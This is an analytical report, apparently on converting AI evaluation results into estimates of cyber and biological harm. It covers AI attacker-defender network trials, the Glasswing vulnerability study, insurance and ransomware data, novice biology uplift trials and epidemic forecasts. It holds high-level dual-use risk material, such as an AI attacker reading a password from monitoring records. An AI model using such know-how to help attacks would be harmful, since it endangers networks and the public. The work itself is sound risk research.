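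The attack also showed how a defender's actions can help the attacker. The Opus defender changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory-set password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the changes. The attacker logged in to that system and read a new password from its records. The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, but later locked itself out of its own computer. Ranking the two defenders by detection speed alone would have put them in the wrong order.

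The zeros on the other network are weaker evidence than they look. Without a defender, the attacker took over only 3 of the 15 computers in its first session of just over four hours, and needed much longer to take the rest. The attacks against defenders lasted less than seven hours, so their zeros should be compared with a few computers, not all 15. The alias2-mini defender also put its blocking rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure there mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

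The trial included only a few sessions of each kind. It also probably overstates how easily defenders can detect an attack, because the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy. The paper cites an earlier contest between AI attackers and defenders that found no significant difference in performance between the two sides. AISI's later Zero Energy tests had no active defender, so they don't show how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

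The trial also lacks the comparison needed to estimate net risk. The attacker was an AI in both conditions and faced either an AI defender or none, whereas most large companies have a security team. Estimating net risk would require human teams on both sides, each working with and without AI, on the same networks and for the same length of time. Running all four combinations would also show whether the two effects multiply, as the break-even formula assumes. Researchers would still have to estimate how often attackers try, whom they choose and what each success costs. They should also repeat the contest with the same teams, because a single round ends before either side can use what it has learned about the other.

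## Check the result against real attacks

If a conversion is right, organisations whose defenders gain AI should suffer fewer or less costly successful attacks than similar organisations without it, though they may still lose more than they did before. In the earlier worked example, attackers' AI raised losses by 27 per cent. If a tool then cut losses by 10 per cent, a company that used to lose $100 million a year would lose $114 million with the tool and $127 million without it. An evaluator who compared the company's losses only with its own past losses would wrongly conclude that the tool had failed.

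The check also requires many attacks. Researchers would have to observe about 1,400 successful attacks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in the number of successful attacks, assuming the attacks are independent. Detecting a 6 per cent fall, roughly what faster response saved each adopter in the cautious case, would take about 4,000 in each group.

### Firms with and without Claude Mythos

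Project Glasswing created a natural experiment because Anthropic gave some companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview while its terms barred others. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used public records to compare flaws in the two groups' software. Thirteen large US firms had access. Twelve were launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and the thirteenth, IBM, joined in May 2026.

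Mosk compared the change at these firms with the change at others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed in the same proportion without the model. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could never join. Many make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before access, and Mosk found no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier.

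However, evidence of attacks on Chinese products takes longer to appear. For exploited flaws, the first evidence appeared a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for the Glasswing firms. Mosk therefore also used 26 large firms from outside China as a comparison, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, for which evidence appears about as quickly as for the Glasswing firms. That comparison stops in May 2026 because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June.

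All the comparison firms could use other AI tools, and attackers did not have Mythos. The study therefore comes closest to measuring the harm averted by giving defenders a better model than anyone else has, and it doesn't measure net risk.

### More flaws disclosed, and no slower repair

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws a month per firm, on top of the previous 29. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 40 to 240 per cent, because there were only 13 firms. High-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent, so the increase was not limited to trivial flaws. The firms' own teams found about 32 flaws a month per firm, up from 4, which suggests that the model led to new discoveries.

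Mythos may not have caused all of the rise. Anthropic's terms also barred the Chinese firms from its public models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the rise linked to Mythos fell to about 63 per cent. That may be too low, because many partners were already using Mythos in March. Relative to the 26 other large firms, the rise was about 40 per cent, but that figure covers only April and May, before the largest increases.

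The Glasswing firms took no longer to ship fixes than before, relative to other companies, according to records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software companies. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. But the records cover only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May, so a backlog of undisclosed flaws may have been growing. Mosk also could not observe when customers installed the fixes.

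### Why a smaller share of flaws led to attacks

The next table shows what happened to exploitation. The "share exploited" is the percentage of disclosed flaws that attackers are known to have used by the end of the period.

| Change after access | Against 267 Chinese firms | Against 26 other large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | +120% | +40% |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.9 points, from 1.4% | −0.6 points, from 1.6% (not significant) |
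| Share exploited within three months | −0.8 points, from 1.7% (not significant) | −1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases | No significant change |

The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk calls this decline "suggestive rather than established" because 13 firms are too few for a precise estimate.

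Even if the decline is real, it doesn't mean that attackers exploited fewer flaws. The share fell because the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws in total. Both before and after the launch, they disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The table below illustrates this dilution by applying the 120 per cent rise to all 13 firms. The last column uses invented figures to add pre-emption, which means defenders fix some flaws before attackers can use them.

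| Per month, all 13 firms | Before | After, dilution only | After, with pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 380 | 830 | 830 |
| Exploited within three months | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Share exploited | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Dilution is almost automatic when defenders find flaws by scanning code. A scan can find flaws that nobody is attacking, whereas many zero-days are discovered only because somebody detects an attack. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning to the list lowers the share exploited, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

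Pre-emption would lower the number of exploited flaws, but probably only after a delay. Mosk points out that before the launch, attackers had already largely developed the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also have only about 24 zero-days in six months, so a fall to 18 could easily be due to chance.

### What the study can rule out

Mosk's estimates imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the number of flaws exploited within three months, from a 68 per cent fall to a 38 per cent rise. This excludes a doubling, but the true effect could be a 30 per cent fall, a 30 per cent rise or no change. The estimate after the launch depends on flaws disclosed in April and May, of which attackers exploited only about 13.

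The evidence on whether publishing more flaws helped attackers is even weaker. For flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, the interval runs from a 78 per cent fall to a 190 per cent rise, so a doubling remains possible.

The firms doubled their defensive output, but nobody has measured a halving of harm. An evaluator could easily have predicted a large benefit by multiplying the 470 extra flaws a month by 1.7 per cent, the share of earlier flaws that attackers exploited. That would suggest the firms had prevented the exploitation of eight flaws a month, more than the 6.5 that attackers were exploiting in total. The 1.7 per cent is too high for this purpose because it includes flaws that defenders knew about only because of an attack.

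A more sophisticated forecast would not have corrected the error. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, gave the new flaws about the same scores as earlier ones. Public exploit code also increased roughly in line with disclosures, relative to the 26 large firms. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, they may switch to other flaws when some are fixed, until the supply runs low, and fixing each flaw would avert little harm at first.

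### Researchers moved to other firms' software

Glasswing also affected people who never had access to Mythos. Many software companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, and those who searched the Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with the firms' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with reporting at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers with no such exposure. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting flaws.

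This could make other companies' customers safer, a benefit that a count of the Glasswing firms' flaws would not include. If outside researchers find more flaws in the comparison firms' software, the gap between the two groups also understates what the model achieved. Attacks that moved from Glasswing products to others would make the gap overstate it.

The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code averaged only about one fewer flaw each every two years. Part of that drop may be the continuation of a decline that began before the launch.

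### Insurance claims

Insurers' records are closer to expected annual loss than counts of flaws, because they include the cost of each incident. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* covers the insurer's mid-size and large business customers. Multiplying the report's three main figures gives the loss per 100 policies in the last row.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
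| Claims per 100 policies | 33.7 | 45.9 |
| Share of claims with a loss | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Average loss per such claim | $784,000 | $470,000 |
| Loss per 100 policies | $1.9 million | $0.7 million |

Claims rose by 36 per cent while losses fell by 62 per cent, so a count of claims would give the wrong sign for the change in losses. But these figures are weak evidence that defenders are winning. The 2026 losses will grow as Resilience settles more claims, and much of the rise in claims came from lawsuits over data collection, not from attacks. A single event can also dominate a period. Incidents at suppliers caused 81.5 per cent of losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3 per cent two years later, and Resilience attributes the drop to the absence of a widespread event.

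The claims also suggest that Glasswing could have affected only a small part of these losses, because software flaws accounted for just 7.0 per cent of them in the first half of 2026. None of the claims involved a flaw that a leading AI model was known to have discovered. Phishing and other deception accounted for 85.3 per cent of losses. Finding more software flaws would not stop the extortion gangs described in Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), which email and phone senior partners at law firms to trick them into giving up data.

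Resilience thinks that AI has made deception more convincing. In one case, criminals used cloned voices of a chief executive and a lawyer to persuade a finance chief to send money. The claim is plausible, but the growing share of losses from deception is poor evidence for it. Losses from deception fell in a year from about $0.9 million to $0.6 million per 100 policies. Their share of all losses rose from 46.9 to 85.3 per cent because other losses fell faster.

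A larger set of claims shows a similar pattern for 2025, before Mythos. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that claims at the insurer Coalition became 3 per cent more frequent, while the average claim fell by 19 per cent to $116,000. Together, these reduced the expected loss per policyholder by about 17 per cent. Coalition credited stronger security and faster response. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) partly credits AI-driven detection for a stable number of incidents in several countries. The number could also have been stable because AI had little effect on either side or helped both equally.

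### Ransomware counts and system-wide indicators

Published counts of ransomware attacks reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, with 2,627 claimed attacks in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) and almost 3,000 in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026). Many counts rely on the websites where gangs name their victims, usually those who have not paid. If more victims refuse to pay, gangs may name more of them even if the number of attacks stays the same. There is some sign that more victims are refusing, since *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that several prominent organisations rejected large demands. Palmer also describes two leading gangs changing their tactics to outdo each other, which could raise the number of attacks even without AI.

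Using several indicators avoids relying on one count. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) sort the available data into three groups: threat (how hard attackers have to work), vulnerability (how weak software is) and consequence (incidents and losses). They found that threat and vulnerability had improved. For instance, the median time to fix serious flaws found in one company's security tests fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days. Most measures of consequence had not improved.

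Their data show that an intermediate measure can be a poor predictor of losses. Organisations took more than 400 days to detect and remove intruders in 2011, and about a dozen days by 2025. With a response elasticity of 0.3, that improvement should cut the loss per intrusion by about 65 per cent. But the median loss per incident was about 15 times as high in 2025 as in 2008. The elasticity could still be right, because attackers' methods, companies' dependence on computers and the reporting of incidents also changed, and losses might have risen even more if detection had stayed slow.

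Some indicators are also hard to interpret. Google counted 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50 per cent more than the year before. Healey and Jain suggest that this could be good news, because attackers need new flaws when defenders quickly patch old ones. This complicates the test for pre-emption at the Glasswing firms, because faster patching could keep the number of zero-days from falling even if the model had removed many flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

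Healey and Jain also expect successful defence to reduce criminals' profits and drive smaller gangs out of business, leaving a few large groups. By that measure, defenders gained ground and then lost it within a year. Resilience cites figures from the security company Check Point showing that the ten largest gangs' share of victims rose from 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 71 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Davison reports that it had fallen below half by the third quarter. These swings suggest that the share is too erratic to test a conversion over a few months.

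### Why rising totals need a comparison group

In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects AI to cause a wave of attacks through software flaws before defenders benefit. He cites a report that several measures of cybercrime have roughly doubled since 2025. His forecast may be right, but to confirm it from the doubling, we would need to estimate how much cybercrime there would have been without AI. Suppose attacks rise from 2,000 to 2,600 a year. If there would have been 2,200 without AI, AI raised the number by 18 per cent, but if there would have been 2,800, AI lowered it by 7 per cent.

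Comparing losses between defenders with and without AI measures the harm that AI averts. It misses most of the harm that AI enables, because attackers' AI raises losses in both groups and its effect largely cancels out. To estimate that harm, researchers could compare types of attack that AI makes much easier with types that it barely affects, and check whether the gap in losses widens when attackers get a better model. They would still have to account for criminals who switch from one type to the other.

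Insurers are well placed to run the comparison for defenders, because they record losses and can ask customers which tools they use. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders and a claims rate of 1.54 per cent, which implies about 1,540 claims a year. If half of its customers adopted a tool, it would take nearly two years to collect the 1,400 claims per group needed to detect a 10 per cent fall, and newer models would probably have replaced the tool by then. Bengio and colleagues call the broader problem an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm, while acting early can entrench measures that don't work. Several insurers could shorten the wait by pooling their claims. They could also offer the tool free to a random half of their customers, so that differences in budgets and existing security would not distort the result.

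## Apply the method to biological threats

Cyber insurers can compare thousands of claims, but biological attacks are too rare to provide a yearly record of losses. Anterola and colleagues, who also tried their method on biological risk, put the rate of successful, sophisticated attacks in modern times at effectively zero. Every input to the expected-loss calculation (attempts, chance of success and harm per success) must therefore come from judgement, and nobody can check the result against real attacks.

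Measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars avoids putting a price on a life and fits the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. But a casualty count leaves out the economic cost of an epidemic, and an evaluator has to say whether it includes injuries. As with catastrophic cyberattacks, the annual probability of an event above a stated size is more informative than an average, because in almost every year nobody would die from a biological attack.

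### What the attacker trials measured

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background switched between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions. AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The researchers call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

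Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that experts took. AI generally improved scores, except on a task for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. This may be because much of AI's value on the other tasks came from finding the right information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use leading AI models, with some safeguards switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

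So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so the results are consistent with anything from a moderate fall in the chance of success to a large rise.

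These two studies show that uplift measured on one kind of task can be a poor predictor of uplift on another. Applying the odds ratio of 4.16 to the laboratory's 6.6 per cent baseline predicts that 23 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The actual rate was 5.2 per cent, and even the top of the trial's confidence interval implies only about 17 per cent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer simulations and laboratory work. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately.

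Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame for the laboratory result, which many people had taken as evidence that hands-on skill was the barrier. They reread participants' notes and conversations for one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed. Only 29 of the 56 had used a combination that could work, so the success rate in the hands-on part was up to 41 per cent instead of 21.

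Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, the number of successes would have doubled to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A more recent trial has the opposite limitation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company gave novices five hours to write a laboratory plan with either its new model, Beam, or the open-weight model Kimi K3. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to release Beam, but it can't show how much either model helps beyond internet access alone. It also can't show which model helps more, because most people in both groups scored zero.

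| Study | Outcome | Comparison group | Group with AI (or the newer model) | What the outcome leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer tasks | 5% | 17% | All physical work |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory tasks completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks together, carrying out an attack |
| Reflection | Score for a written plan | 8 of 10 scored zero (Kimi K3) | 9 of 10 scored zero (Beam) | All physical work, and whether the plan would succeed |

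The three do not measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic, whether they would be caught, or how far a disease would spread.

### What defenders' results measure

Measured results for defenders are scarcer, and their units are further from lives saved. The clearest example is customer screening by companies that make DNA to order. When a customer orders a sequence of concern, the company should check who the customer is and whether the request is legitimate. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarises a study in which Acelas and colleagues gave five AI models 41 customer profiles with simulated orders. The best model passed 90 per cent of the checks, against about 80 per cent for human screeners. AI cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, which includes the time a person spent reviewing the AI's report.

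The pass rate doesn't measure the share of dangerous orders stopped, and even that share would not convert directly into harm, because an attacker can try several suppliers. If each of five suppliers independently stopped 80 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who tried them all would have a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one order filled. At 90 per cent, the chance would fall to 41 per cent. But if one of the five made no checks, it would fill the order however accurate the other four were. The lower cost could therefore matter more than the better accuracy, since cost is one reason suppliers don't check their customers.

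Multiplying saved time by the number of defenders would not measure the harm averted. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA orders. If AI saved 50 people 30 per cent of their time, the saving would be worth about $2 million a year at $70 an hour. The harm averted could be far larger or close to zero, depending on whether more suppliers adopted the checks.

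### Turn saved days into lives

For outbreak detection and vaccine development, the natural unit is days. An epidemic model can convert days into lives. Early in an outbreak, infections double at a roughly constant rate:

*Infections before the response = infections at the start × 2^(days until the response ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections, 1 per cent of infected people die, and a response after 60 days stops the spread completely. The table shows how many lives a faster response would save.

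| Doubling time | Deaths with a response after 60 days | Lives saved by responding 1 day sooner | Lives saved by responding 7 days sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 4,100 | 530 | 2,500 |
| 6 days | 1,000 | 110 | 570 |
| 10 days | 64 | 4 | 25 |

Saving one day prevents over 100 times as many deaths in the fastest outbreak as in the slowest. Saving seven days prevents less than seven times as many deaths as saving one, because each additional day shrinks an epidemic that the earlier days have already made smaller.

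As with incident response, a saved day helps only if it lies on the slowest path. Suppose it takes 20 days to detect an outbreak. Developing and testing a vaccine then takes 100 days, while preparing factories takes 130 days at the same time, and delivery takes another 30:

*Time to protection = detection + the longer of development and factory preparation + delivery*

The total is 180 days. If AI takes 20 days off development, the vaccine arrives no sooner, because the factories still aren't ready. Taking 20 days off factory preparation brings the vaccine forward by 20 days, but taking off 40 brings it forward by only 30, because development then becomes the slower task. Each day saved in detection brings the vaccine forward by a day if everything else has to wait for detection.

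The doubling formula won't work for a vaccine that takes 180 days, because an epidemic slows down as people become immune or avoid contact. The standard SIR model allows for immunity by tracking how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. As a rough estimate, if 2,000 people are dying each day and the vaccine would cut that to 500, having it one day sooner saves about 1,500 lives.

To get harm averted per year, the evaluator multiplies the lives saved by the annual chance of such an outbreak. If that chance is 1 per cent, the 530 lives in the table become 5.3 lives a year. Faster detection would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so counting only deliberate attacks would understate its benefit.

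### Forecasts on one scale

Because there is so little data, researchers have asked experts to estimate the annual probability of an epidemic under different conditions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people how the outcome of a laboratory trial like Hong's would change their estimates. Righetti (2025) modeled attacks by individuals or very small groups in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, then asked 11 reviewers for their own figures.

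| Forecast | AI capability assumed | Annual probability without it | With it | With it and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% | 1.5% | – |
| Same | AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues, median | 25% of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks, against 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | – |
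| Righetti | AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and helps plan an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% | – |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |

The two surveys and Righetti count slightly different events. The surveys count any human-caused epidemic that kills about 100,000 people or more, including accidents, and Parry's also counts one that causes $1 trillion in damage. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by lone actors.

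The survey by Parry and colleagues comes closest to an exchange rate between trial results and harm. A fivefold rise in novices' success would raise the annual probability from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, a factor of about 2.3. Multiplying the whole baseline by five, as one might in a simple cyber calculation, would give 1.5 per cent. The lower figure makes sense if novices pose only part of the risk. For example, it would result if a third of the baseline rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest didn't change.

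Forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the trial's novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. The median estimate of outbreak risk then fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This is a reason to doubt the first row of the table, because OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, but a trial that included the same model later found no clear uplift.

The second row puts AI capability and safeguards on one scale. AI makes an epidemic 4.2 times as likely, so safeguards would have to cut the risk by 76 per cent to break even. The median expert thought they would cut it by 68 per cent, which leaves an increase of 0.1 percentage points. The safeguards were closed models that resist misuse, and compulsory checks on DNA orders and customers. Keeping models closed stops working as a safeguard if open models catch up. The forecast doesn't cover defenders' own use of AI.

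Righetti then converts the probabilities into expected deaths, which rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion. That implies $8.3 million per death. At the US government's current value of $14.2 million, the total would be $170 billion. The choice of dollar value is a minor source of uncertainty compared with the death estimate, because the 90 per cent range for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

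Those figures also allow a rough break-even point in days. If deaths double every five days until the response, defenders need to respond 14 days sooner to offset a sevenfold rise in expected deaths:

*Days needed = doubling time × log₂(expected deaths with attackers' AI ÷ expected deaths without it)*

Righetti's reviewers expected a fourfold rise, to 8,000 deaths, which defenders would need to save 10 days to offset. Both estimates of the days needed are probably too low, because growth slows in an epidemic large enough to kill millions, so each day saved prevents a smaller share of deaths.

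A decade of observation would hardly help anyone choose between these forecasts. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years is 97 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and still 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

### Too little evidence for a threshold

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a quantitative limit on biological risk. They divide an attack into six stages. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, while physical work and practical skill still limit the others. Large gains in planning may therefore barely change the chance of a complete attack. However, Anterola and colleagues also cite signs that automation is weakening these physical and practical barriers.

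For cyberattacks, they could use AISI's simulated network to test a long attack. They found no biological test that covers the whole chain, has outside validation and is still hard enough to tell models apart. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's series of trials with experts, which measured an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, reported without margins of error. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 2.53 times for Opus 4 from another trial, so the choice of test can change the result more than the difference between two models does.

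Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future limit. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The limit would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded a set value, such as 2, and the uplift came mainly from the physical stages. With a value of 2, the first condition would require at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would more than double attackers' success.

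This rule is cautious, but an imprecise study could trigger it. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues implies a roughly 13 per cent chance that AI more than doubled success on a typical laboratory task, even though their best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase. Larger trials would reduce such false alarms. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in the largest trial so far.
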